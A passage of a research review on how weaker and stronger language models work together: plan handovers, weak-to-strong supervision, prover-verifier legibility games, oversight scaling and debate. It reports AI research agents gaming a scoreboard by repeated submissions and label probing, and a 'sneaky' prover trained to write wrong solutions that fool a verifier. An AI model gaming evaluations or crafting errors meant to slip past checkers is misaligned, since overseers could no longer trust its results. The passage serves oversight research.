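| Clinical records | Qwen3.5 4B, 27B | 60.0 | 88.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Financial documents | Qwen3.5 4B, 27B | 28.7 | 20.0 | 60.0 | 57.3 |
| Software repair | Qwen3.5 4B, 27B | 28.2 | 40.3 | 19.8 | 47.6 |
| Software repair | GPT-OSS 20B, 120B | 8.1 | 14.6 | 6.8 | 25.8 |
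| General tool use | GPT-OSS 20B, 120B | 18.7 | 24.6 | 38.8 | 29.8 |
| Competition maths | GPT-OSS 20B, 120B | 50.0 | 43.8 | 75.0 | 75.0 |

To compare the roles, Jiang and colleagues average the benefit of a better planner over both executors:

planner's effect = ½ × (gain with the small executor + gain with the large executor)

For clinical records, a better planner raises the score by ½ × (28 + 30), or 29 points on average, and a better executor raises it by 3. For financial documents, a better planner lowers the score by 5.7 points and a better executor raises it by 34.3. *PEAR* suggests that the planner matters more, but these results show that this isn't true for every kind of work.

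A plausible reason for the difference is that the clinical tasks depend largely on choosing the right request to a records system, which a plan can specify. In the financial tasks, even with a plan, the executor has to find and interpret figures in long documents itself.

The evidence that large models' plans harmed small executors is weaker. The finance percentages are consistent with a test of 150 questions, which would make the 8.7-point drop about 1.8 standard errors. All four maths scores are multiples of 1/16, so that test may have had very few problems. If the clinical records test had 50 tasks, as its percentages suggest, the 28-point gain there is about 3.4 standard errors.

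A capable model can do badly when it executes another capable model's plans. On software repair, Opus 4.6 scored 66.4% and GLM 5.1 scored 68.0% when each executed its own plans, but GLM scored only 32.0% with Opus's plans. MiniMax M2.7, which was much weaker on these tasks, rose from 20.2% with its own plans to 60.1% with Opus's and 76.2% with GPT-5.4's. A developer would therefore have to test the particular planner and executor together.

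The format of a plan can also lower a weaker model's accuracy. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) compared free-form plans with plans that had to fit a fixed data structure. Weaker models lost accuracy with the fixed structure, mainly because they made formatting errors, while free-form plans preserved or improved their accuracy. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 never broke the format.

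### Whether agents keep to their plans

A good plan helps only if it affects what the executor does. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then act with it in their prompt. A program checked whether each run included the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between.

The researchers report that agents kept to the plan's structure in about 22 to 45% of runs on household tasks, web tasks and software repair, except for Gemma 4 26B, which did so in only 12% of its software runs. On a fourth benchmark, WebArena, agents kept to it in 42 to 68% of runs. Agents followed longer plans less often. In the household game, ALFWorld, they followed 37 to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5 to 21% of those with six or seven.

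These figures are approximate. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the program's agreement with two human judges was 0.31 and 0.34, though the judges' agreement with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.35. Leaving a plan is sometimes sensible, for instance when an agent finds the object it wants before it has searched every cupboard. Because each model was working from its own plan, a gap between a strong author and a weak executor can't explain the results.

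Oota and colleagues then had software control the order of work instead of relying on the agent to follow the text. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash in ALFWorld.

| Method | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0 |
| Plan in the prompt | 48.0 |
| Software runs a fixed plan | 55.6 |
| Software runs one step at a time and the model revises the rest | 63.3 |
| Software assigns subgoals to separate workers | 84.0 |
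| Software runs several plans and a model picks the best result | 91.8 |

The researchers highlight the rise from 48.0% to 91.8%, but the method that reached 91.8% gets several attempts at each task. Enforcing a single fixed plan added only 7.6 points. The larger gains came with other changes, such as revising the plan or dividing the work differently. Ratings of the plans' quality correlated only weakly with success (0.18 at most), so a plan that reads well may be no easier to carry out.

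### Giving the executor a task it can do

Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, looked more directly at whether a small model struggles with the steps themselves or with keeping track of them. They gave four models written business procedures, such as checks on dangerous goods, either all at once or one step at a time. In the step-by-step version, software released the next step only after the model had reported on the current one. People had written the original procedures, so the study tests how to deliver instructions rather than how well a strong model plans.

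The smallest model, Ministral 3 8B, used at least half of the expected tools in 76% of runs when given the whole procedure and in 95% when given single steps. The share of runs in which it did this and also gave the right answer rose from 61.0% to 67.5%. Schabert and Peters infer that the model could do each step but had trouble reconstructing the procedure from a long text, which would make the failure procedural.

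The 6.5-point gain overstates the practical benefit. Accuracy rose by only 2.3 points when every right answer counted, however the model reached it, and that rise could be chance. The three larger models lost 2.5 to 4.7 points on that measure. Single steps also cost two to three times as much and worked badly when an early choice depended on later parts of the procedure. On one video classification task, the average score for correct answers with adequate tool use fell by 21.6 points.

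Another arrangement lets the weaker model do the work and ask a stronger one for help when it needs it. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* reports that Claude Haiku scored 19.7% alone on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and 41.2% when it could consult Claude Opus. The weaker model can ask about problems it actually meets, but it has to recognise that it needs help, and it may never ask if it is confident in a wrong answer.

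A handover is therefore most likely to succeed when the weaker model can already do each step of the plan and software or a stronger model tracks progress. If a step is too hard, as reading financial documents seems to have been for Qwen3.5 4B, the stronger model should do that step itself. Handing over unfinished reasoning is riskier than handing over a plan when the weaker model nearly always fails the problem, because the remaining part may be as hard for it as the original problem.

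## Weaker models that train or instruct stronger ones

A weaker model can also train or instruct a stronger one. In weak-to-strong supervision, the weak model stands in for people who may have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers use tasks whose correct answers they know, because people who can't judge a system's work can't tell whether their supervision succeeded.

The weaker model can provide labels for training or instructions for the prompt. Checking a stronger model's finished work is a separate problem.

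### Training on a weaker model's labels

Burns and colleagues ran their experiment in 2023, with models from the GPT-4 family that differed up to ten-million-fold in training compute. It works as follows:

1. The researchers train a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers.
2. The supervisor labels new examples and gets some of them wrong.
3. The researchers train a larger model, the student, on those labels alone.
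4. They train another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find the ceiling.

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The performance gap recovered is then

(75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 0.5

EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open models, notes that a student scores 0 if it imitates its supervisor perfectly, including the supervisor's flaws. A positive score therefore means the student did better than the labels it learned from.

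Burns and colleagues used three kinds of task. In the first, the model answered questions with two possible answers, adapted from 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics and common sense. In the second, it had to find the best first move in chess puzzles. In the third, called reward modelling, it had to predict which of several chatbot replies people would prefer. Developers use such predictions to train chatbots, so this task is the closest of the three to real alignment work.

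| Task | Gap recovered from weak labels alone | A method that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | More than 20%, and often more than 50% for the largest students | Strengthening the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size | Training a series of intermediate models |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training the student on the text of the conversations |

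Students did better than their supervisors in almost every setting. Larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less of it in chess. Burns and colleagues concluded from the poor results in reward modelling that ordinary training on human ratings will probably not be enough for systems far more capable than people.

Their most successful remedy was a confidence loss, which makes it easier for the student to contradict its supervisor. In simplified form,

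loss = (1 − α) × mismatch with the weak label + α × mismatch with the student's own current answer

When α is 0, the student trains only on the weak labels. As α rises, its own answers get more weight. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made smaller students slightly worse, presumably because their own answers were less reliable.

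Burns and colleagues give two main reasons why the experiment may make the real problem look easier than it is. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, which may make human mistakes easy for them to copy, whereas the students in the experiment had no similar practice at imitating small models. Second, the students had learned from text in which people discuss questions much like the test questions, which may have made their knowledge unusually easy to bring out. Knowledge that no one has written down could be harder to reach.

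As a partial check on the second problem, they used AlexNet, an early image-recognition model, to supervise models that had learned from unlabeled images. These models still did much better than AlexNet.

### Deciding which labels to trust

The best recent results with labels from weaker models come from discarding many of the labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate how likely each of the weak model's answers was to be correct. The network's input is the weak model's activations, the numbers that model computes while answering, at the last token of the answer. The stronger model then trains only on the answers rated most likely to be correct.

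They report a figure called recovery, which starts from the untrained student's score instead of the supervisor's:

recovery = (trained student − untrained student) ÷ (student trained on correct labels − untrained student)

The two measures can give very different impressions. The table shows both for Qwen3 14B, supervised by Qwen3 0.6B, on multiple-choice general-knowledge questions. The supervisor scored 52.6%.

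| Training of the 14B student | Score (%) | Performance gap recovered | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 86.0 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Trusted weak labels | 87.1 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Correct labels | 87.0 | 1 | 1 |

By Burns and colleagues' measure, the student had closed 78% of the gap before any training, because it was already much better than its supervisor. Recovery better measures what the training added here, and it shows that random weak labels produced most of this student's improvement.

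Filtering mattered much more for OLMo2 13B, a student from another model family. Random weak labels from the 1B model raised its score only from 73.8% to 74.7%, while trusted labels raised it to 80.9%, close to the 81.2% it reached with correct labels. On competition maths, a supervisor solved only about 4% of the problems, but its trusted answers raised Qwen3 4B from 10.9% to 22.0%, compared with 22.9% when it was trained on correct answers.

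In chess, Qwen3 14B solved 44.1% of the test puzzles after training on the weak model's trusted labels and 39.9% after training on correct ones. Most of this advantage came from the choice of puzzles rather than from better labels, because the filter favoured easier puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the filtered puzzles but corrected their labels, Qwen3 14B still scored 43.6%.

Using each trained student to supervise the next larger model helped, as it had in Burns and colleagues' chess experiment, and Qwen3 14B reached 48.2% at the end of this chain. But the method did not always close the gap. On chess, OLMo2 13B reached 41.5% with trusted labels and 54.5% with correct ones.

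The method is also less suited to human supervisors than these scores suggest. The filter must learn from examples with known answers, although these can come from an easier or better-studied test. It became less reliable when the form of the task changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also depends on the supervisor's internal activations, and developers have no equivalent data for a human supervisor.

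Other methods train a small model with reinforcement learning, which takes less compute than training a large one this way, and then pass on what it learned to a stronger model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the change that this training made in the small model as a reward signal for a stronger student. It reports that this takes a fraction of the compute and gives better results than training the student directly with reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. The method can fail when the small model's improvement is irrelevant to the kind of text the student writes.

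In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student that learned from a smaller maths expert improved from 38.9% to 56.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The expert scored 51.8%, well above the student's starting score, so it was weaker only in size. The student outscored its teacher after training, but this gain is less surprising than one from a teacher that scored lower than the student at the start.

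### AI agents that look for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues later gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the small supervisor and Qwen3 4B as the larger student. The Qwen models had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

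One of the agents' methods, which recovered 93%, shows that a weak supervisor may need to contribute little. It searches the student's internal activity for a pattern that distinguishes the two replies consistently when their order is swapped. This pattern separates good replies from bad ones without showing which group is which, so the method picks the interpretation that agrees with most of the weak labels. It also uses the labels to weight each example. This fits Burns and colleagues' idea that a supervisor may only have to bring out knowledge already in the student.

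The best method would probably fall short of the 97% elsewhere. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the correct label. On maths, an agent ignored the supervisor after noticing that the most common answer was usually right. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

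Results on new tasks are more informative. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on coding. The second method recovered 75% on maths but made the student worse on coding, where the first guesses it relied on were much less accurate. Wen and colleagues also took a method that had recovered 78% in the original test and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. The model improved by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they extracted the model's preferences too crudely, so this one trial doesn't show that the approach fails on large models.

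The agents had an advantage because a single score measured success on their problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that agents also beat 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, at reducing faults such as deception. Benchmarks can measure those faults too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that where nobody can measure success as directly, agents are likely to produce convincing research with systematic errors that people miss. If agents were used to solve weak-to-strong supervision in general, people could therefore struggle to check their work, which is the problem the research is supposed to solve.

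### Small models that learn to write instructions

A weak model can also help a strong one without changing its weights. Ge, Li and Huang (2025), in *WST*, used reinforcement learning to train small author models to write a prompt for each question that a larger executor had to answer. The reward is

reward = executor's average score with the prompt − its average score without the prompt

On maths, the researchers averaged ten of the executor's answers with the prompt and ten without it. The author's reward is the difference between the two averages. If the executor gets seven answers right with the prompt and five without it, the reward is 0.2. If it gets four right with the prompt, the reward is −0.1. The author therefore learns to help the executor, even on problems the author can't solve itself.

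The models that wrote the instructions had 0.5 or 1.5 billion weights, and the models that followed them had 7 or 8 billion. Ge and colleagues report improvements of 98% on competition maths, 45% on school maths and 134% on a test of whether replies are helpful and harmless. These are relative gains, and the absolute scores appear only in a chart. A 98% gain could mean a rise from 10% to about 20% or from 50% to 99%, and a model that starts at 60% can't achieve it. The 134% is even harder to interpret because it is a gain in ratings from reward models, whose scale has no natural zero.

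Before reinforcement learning, the same small models didn't help the executors. Prompts from GPT-4o, a much more capable model that hadn't had this training, slightly lowered performance on school maths and on the test of replies. In these comparisons, training on the executor's results mattered more than the prompt writer's general ability.

*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) supports this with newer models. The researchers trained small Qwen models to give advice on individual tasks, whereas in Anthropic's advisor strategy the adviser is the stronger model. The table shows results for the executors used in training.

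| Task and executor | Alone | Untrained adviser | Trained adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations, GPT-4.1 mini (% correct) | 64.8 | 52.0 | 76.8 |
| Translation from Kalamang, GPT-4o mini (similarity score) | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Software repair, Gemini 2.5 Flash (% solved) | 61.2 | 52.6 | 61.2 |

In software repair, the adviser was meant to save time. The trained adviser cut the average number of steps from 19.1 to 14.4 without reducing the share of problems solved. The untrained adviser cut the number slightly further, but the agent solved fewer problems.

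The researchers then gave the trained advisers to stronger executors without further training. GPT-5.2's score on the tax calculations rose from 67.2% to 85.6%. Gemini 3 Pro needed 26.3 steps instead of 31.7, or 17% fewer. The paper's summary gives 24.6%, which is the reduction for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On translation, GPT-5 improved only from 46.2 to 47.8, because it could already do most of what the adviser had learned to help with.

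The tax test had only 25 questions, and the percentages are consistent with five attempts at each. If all 125 attempts were independent, GPT-5.2's gain would be 3.5 standard errors and GPT-4.1 mini's loss would be 2.1. Both figures overstate the certainty, because repeated attempts at the same questions provide less information than attempts at new ones.

The advisers were most useful when they had learned something the executor didn't know, such as how long a review a particular user wanted. On MATH-500, a set of ordinary competition problems, a trained adviser did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's performance. A small model can therefore be a useful adviser to a stronger one, but it needs specialised knowledge that the stronger model lacks.

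### Small models that write programs for stronger ones

Instructions can also be programs. *Weak-for-Strong* (Nie, Feng and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7B model to write workflows, which are Python programs that call a stronger model and process its answers. The small model writes a workflow, receives the workflow's score and some of its mistakes, and writes another, for ten rounds. In training, it received a reward of 1 for a workflow that beat all earlier ones, 0.5 for one that beat only the previous one, and 0 otherwise.

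The table compares three ways of using GPT-4o mini as the executor. In the middle column, GPT-4o wrote the workflows in the same system without special training. The 7B model had no training on the last two tests. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Request to reason step by step | Workflows from GPT-4o | Workflows from the trained 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths with large numbers | 39.5 | 60.6 | 76.6 |
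| Competition maths | 56.9 | 58.6 | 63.0 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 72.4 | 86.0 | 86.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 36.7 | 39.8 | 45.9 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 88.8 | 92.7 | 95.4 |

The trained small model wrote the better workflows on all five tests, though its lead on MBPP was tiny. The improvement over a plain request comes partly from tools, because a workflow can run code and call the executor several times. Repeated calls alone don't explain the largest gain, which was on large numbers, because taking the most common of five answers raised that score only to 45.0%. Running code probably accounts for more of the gain.

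In *Allspark* (2026), a trained small model and an unchanged stronger one take turns continuing the same chain of reasoning, and the stronger model gives the final answer. The guidability test reverses these roles, so the weaker model must finish.

In these experiments, correct answers, software tests or separate reward models provide the reward, so the small models don't determine what counts as a good result, whereas Burns and colleagues' supervisors did. The experiments therefore show how a weak model can make a strong one more useful on tasks that software can score, but they provide little evidence about supervising work that nobody can score.

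### Poor guidance in strong and weak hands

A strong model can often fill in a step that a weak author left out, or ignore text unrelated to the task, as Qwen 32B did with a nearly irrelevant prompt from a 0.5B model. A weak model using a skill written by a strong one can't easily add a missing check, because it may not know the check is needed.

Burns and colleagues' results with prompts fit this account. They put five examples labeled by the weak supervisor in the student's prompt instead of training the student. Small students did poorly, but the largest did at least as well as students trained on weak labels. Correct labels still worked better than weak ones, so the supervisor's mistakes somewhat affected even strong students.

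The advantage is less dependable when guidance is wrong. The untrained adviser lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score on tax calculations, even though GPT-4.1 mini had already written its own answer and only had to decide whether to revise it. In *WikiSkill*, a 4B model's spreadsheet skills badly hurt Gemini 3.5 Flash's performance. To resist a bad instruction, a model must recognise that it is bad and then disobey it. Strong models are generally better at recognising bad instructions, but developers also train them to follow instructions, which may make them less likely to disobey.

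The successes of weak authors also can't be fairly compared with the failures of strong ones. Asawa and colleagues estimate that training an adviser on 200 examples takes 32,000 calls to the executor, so the adviser gets a lot of feedback on what helps. Strong authors often write a skill once, without seeing the weak model use it. When they do get feedback, as in SkillOpt, their guidance improves too. Differences in how much the guidance was tested may therefore explain some of the apparent asymmetry between strong and weak readers.

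### When the student learns the supervisor's mistakes

The main objection to training on weak labels is that a strong student may learn the errors too. A model that reads bad advice can ignore it, but training on weak labels rewards the student for reproducing them, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student should imitate its supervisor perfectly and therefore perform no better than it.

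They saw signs of this well before that point. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on reward modelling often rose and then fell before it had trained on every label once. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap in reward modelling and 15 more on language tasks, but finding that point requires correct labels, which a real supervisor would lack. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found a similar pattern in a mathematical analysis of simple neural networks. With plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but further training can reduce its accuracy.

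Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to memorise them. Burns and colleagues' early experiments suggest that copying depends on the kind of mistake, because students improved more on their supervisors when the errors were hard to imitate. For example, a student can easily learn a supervisor's habit of always preferring the longer reply, but random mislabelling gives it no pattern to learn.

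Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this precise for a simplified kind of student, one whose predictions depend linearly on its training labels. The student filters out errors that it has no way to represent and inherits the rest:

student's squared error = error it would make even with correct labels + inherited part of the supervisor's error

Suppose the first term is 2. One supervisor has a squared error of 5, of which the student inherits 1, and another has an error of 4, of which the student inherits 3. The first supervisor is less accurate, but its student has an error of only 3. The second supervisor's student has an error of 5, which is higher than the supervisor's own. Choosing the more accurate supervisor would therefore produce the worse student. Language model training is not linear in this way, so the formula suggests what can happen but does not predict it.

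Misleading associations are a common source of errors that a student can learn. A weak model that has mostly seen camels in deserts may label a cow in a desert as a camel, and the student can pick up the same shortcut. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes a second round of training on only the student's most confident examples, using a loss function that is less sensitive to wrong labels. The second round consistently improved results in the paper's tests.

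Such methods can't remove every error. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, for a simple statistical model, that training on biased weak labels does not generally lead to the right answer, however many labels there are. Li and Cai construct two situations that can't be told apart without correct labels. In one, a student does better than the supervisor it learns from, and in the other it does worse. A small number of correct labels may be enough to tell them apart.

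## Strong models that write for a weaker checker

Anyone who supervises a more capable system has to read some of what it writes. The strong model is then writing for a weaker reader, as it does when it writes a skill or a plan, but this reader is checking whether the work is right instead of following instructions.

Suppose a strong model tells a weaker one to prove by induction that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The weaker model must supply both steps of the induction, proving the first case and showing that each case leads to the next, and work out the algebra itself. A finished proof is easier to check. The first line is 1 = 1². The second adds the next odd number, 2n + 1, to the sum of the first n odd numbers, n², to get n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². A model that would never have found this proof may still be able to confirm each line.

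A model following instructions can usually assume they are meant to help, but a checker has to allow for mistakes and even deception. A checker is also more likely to make a mistake on longer work. If it wrongly objects to 1% of correct lines, and these errors are independent, it will reject about 40% of correct 50-line proofs.

### Training a model to convince a small verifier

Training a model only to get right answers can make its work harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4-family model on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually were largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

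The researchers, at OpenAI, tried to prevent this with a prover-verifier game. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each is to be correct. The prompt gives the prover one of two roles. In the helpful role it should write a correct solution that the verifier accepts, and in the "sneaky" role an incorrect one that the verifier accepts. Training works as follows:

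1. The researchers train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. They train the prover in both roles against that verifier, using reinforcement learning.
3. They add the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training data and repeat the process, starting both models again from their original weights.

The sneaky solutions train the verifier on convincing errors. Ideally, the verifier would accept every correct solution from the helpful prover (completeness) and reject every incorrect solution that a similar prover could write (soundness). Real models can only approximate these properties.

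The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with others that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role:

advantage = verifier's score for the solution − average score of the group

A solution with an advantage of zero or less gets a reward of −1. Any other solution gets a reward equal to its advantage if it fits the prover's role, and the negative of its advantage if it doesn't. Suppose four solutions have scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 1. The first has an advantage of 2, so in the helpful role its reward is +2 if it is correct and −2 if it is wrong. In the sneaky role, these rewards are reversed. The other three solutions get −1 whether or not they are correct.

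Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness ahead of persuasion in the helpful role and incorrectness ahead of persuasion in the sneaky role, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of the errors.

With the first reward, the helpful prover became more accurate over successive rounds, and the sneaky prover generally needed more training to find errors that fooled the verifier. In a trial, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements, and they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, the helpful prover solved substantially more problems than the starting model, and its solutions were just as easy to judge.

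The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. In an earlier pilot with ten contractors, people became worse at judging them over successive rounds, which suggests that the game also taught the prover to write errors that people miss. But the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so learning or fatigue may have affected the results.

The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the prover, solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused these failures. They suggest that a very weak verifier may be unable to check the work at all, while a prover can more easily predict the mistakes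 of a verifier much like itself.

The verifier learned from problems with known answers, whereas the weak supervisors in weak-to-strong generalization have to label examples without knowing the answers. The method would therefore help with problems that nobody can grade only if the legible writing learned on gradable problems carried over to them. The experiment did not test this.

### The accuracy given up for legibility

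The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, scoring 60% against 80% according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. This drop in accuracy is known as the legibility tax. It may have arisen partly because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation. Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem and a second turn its working into a clear proof.

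Kim and Lee tried this with much smaller models. They trained Llama 2 7B as a solver for school maths problems, then trained another copy as a translator that rewrites solutions without changing the answer. The verifier was Qwen2 1.5B. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%. A model trained with a version of the ordinary game scored only 22.3%.

The translator thus avoided nearly all of the loss in accuracy, but it is less clear how much it improved legibility. Kim and Lee observed that its solutions generally became shorter and better structured, but did not test them on people. They also acknowledged that the model trained with the ordinary game couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may have made its score unusually low.

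A faithful translator also preserves the solver's mistakes. In this test, about 43% of the translator's solutions gave a wrong answer. The training reward discourages it from making wrong answers especially convincing, but it still has to argue for them. A reader who takes clear writing as a sign of accuracy could be worse off with the translation than with the original.

### Whether weak models can follow strong reasoning

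In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how well readers could act on a model's reasoning and how well they could check it, using the same models' work for both. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 freely available models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions.

For the first test, they cut correct reasoning off at many points and had two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama 3.2 1B, finish it. They scored the model that wrote the reasoning by the small models' average accuracy across all the cuts, a measure called transfer utility. This test compares the models that wrote the reasoning, whereas Li and Goyal's similar guidability test mainly compares the models that continue it.

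In the second test, small models read complete reasoning and judged whether it was correct. The table compares four of the models that wrote the reasoning. The last column gives the checkers' F1 score on maths reasoning with naturally occurring errors, which is 1 when they flag every wrong solution and no correct ones.

| Author of the reasoning | Author's accuracy (%) | Transfer rank out of 12 | Checkers' F1 on maths |
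|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 81 | 11 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76 | 9 | 0.63 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70 | 1 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 3 | 0.85 |

The most accurate author was therefore one of the hardest to follow. Across all the models, more accurate authors tended to have modestly lower transfer utility (a correlation of −0.39). Longer reasoning tended to be easier to continue (a correlation of 0.68), probably because it left out fewer steps. Training a model to reason briefly may save tokens but remove steps that a weaker reader needs.

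The link between how well small models could continue a piece of work and how well they could check it varied by subject. On maths, checkers raised fewer false alarms about work by author models whose solutions the small models could continue, with correlations of about 0.9 for Phi-3-Mini. On logic questions, false alarms also fell, but the checkers caught no more errors. On science questions, the relationship disappeared after the researchers controlled for length. This is probably because a small model can confirm a line of algebra from the page but can't confirm a chemistry fact it doesn't know.

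These correlations come from only 12 authors, and they don't prove that training a model to be easier to continue would make it easier to check. The natural errors came from different problems for different authors, so their F1 scores are less comparable. When the researchers inserted errors instead, GPT-OSS 120B's score was much closer to the others, at 0.83 compared with 0.93 for Kimi and 0.90 for DeepSeek-R1.

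Developers could train for this quality directly. The method in *Beyond Correctness* (2026) stops a model's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and gives the model extra reward if another model can finish it correctly. AgentBrew similarly tests notes on their reader, but the method in *Beyond Correctness* also uses the result to update the writing model's weights. Roytburg and colleagues note that this training improved the models' abilities but that its effect on legibility is unknown. They also found that three existing reward models gave almost no extra credit to correct reasoning that small models could continue. Ordinary training with such reward models therefore does little to reward a model for writing for a weaker reader.

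### How oversight changes with the size of the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how often a weaker overseer will succeed. They had models play four games against one another and gave each model two ratings per game, one as the overseer and one as the system being overseen. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((system's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

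The overseer has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal and a 9% chance when its rating is 400 points lower. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. They assume that a game rating stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when more ability no longer helps.

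In the debate game, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a third judges which is right. On questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In a game about finding hidden flaws in code, extra ability helped the overseen system more than the overseer. The same gap in general ability can therefore matter much more in one task than in another.

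The researchers also estimated the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed. If an overseer has a 600-point advantage over a system of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to either rating, the overseer would succeed 76% of the time when directly overseeing a system 400 points more capable. If a model halfway between them served as an intermediate overseer, each step would succeed 91% of the time, and both would succeed 83% of the time. But if the first overseer had no initial advantage, the extra step would lower the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

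For a 400-point gap in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimate that nested oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in the other three games. A judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time in debate, whereas random play almost never wins the other games, so the higher rate doesn't show that oversight works better in debate. The estimates are also extrapolations, because the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart.

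### Weak judges and strong debaters

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps a weaker judge. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or visual logic puzzle and defended it. A second copy of the strong model, the critic, then agreed or disagreed with the answer and argued for its view. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer.

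The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The table shows how much debate changed that score, in points. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the answer itself, first without a critic and then with one.

| Task | Debater / judge | Problems each solved alone (%) | Change with debate | Judge checked for itself (%) |
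|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B / Qwen3.5 35B | 73.7 / 65.2 | +14.0 | 99 → 98 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 65.2 / 52.0 | −0.2 | 67 → 53 |
| Code | GPT-OSS 120B / GPT-OSS 20B | 67.7 / 59.0 | +1.4 | 82 → 31 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 / 12.5 | +14.0 | 88 → 91 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5 / 28.8 | +15.7 | 100 → 100 |

The gap in solving ability did not predict where debate would help. The first and third pairs had almost the same gap, but only the first benefited. Debate helped where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic had almost no advantage, and the judge often just summarised what the critic said.

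Five pairs are too few to establish this as a rule, and the size of the gain depended partly on the prompt. With simpler instructions to the judge, the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points. The critic's first message provided all the benefit. Removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the pairs that benefited, so a developer could ask for a single critique instead of running a full debate.

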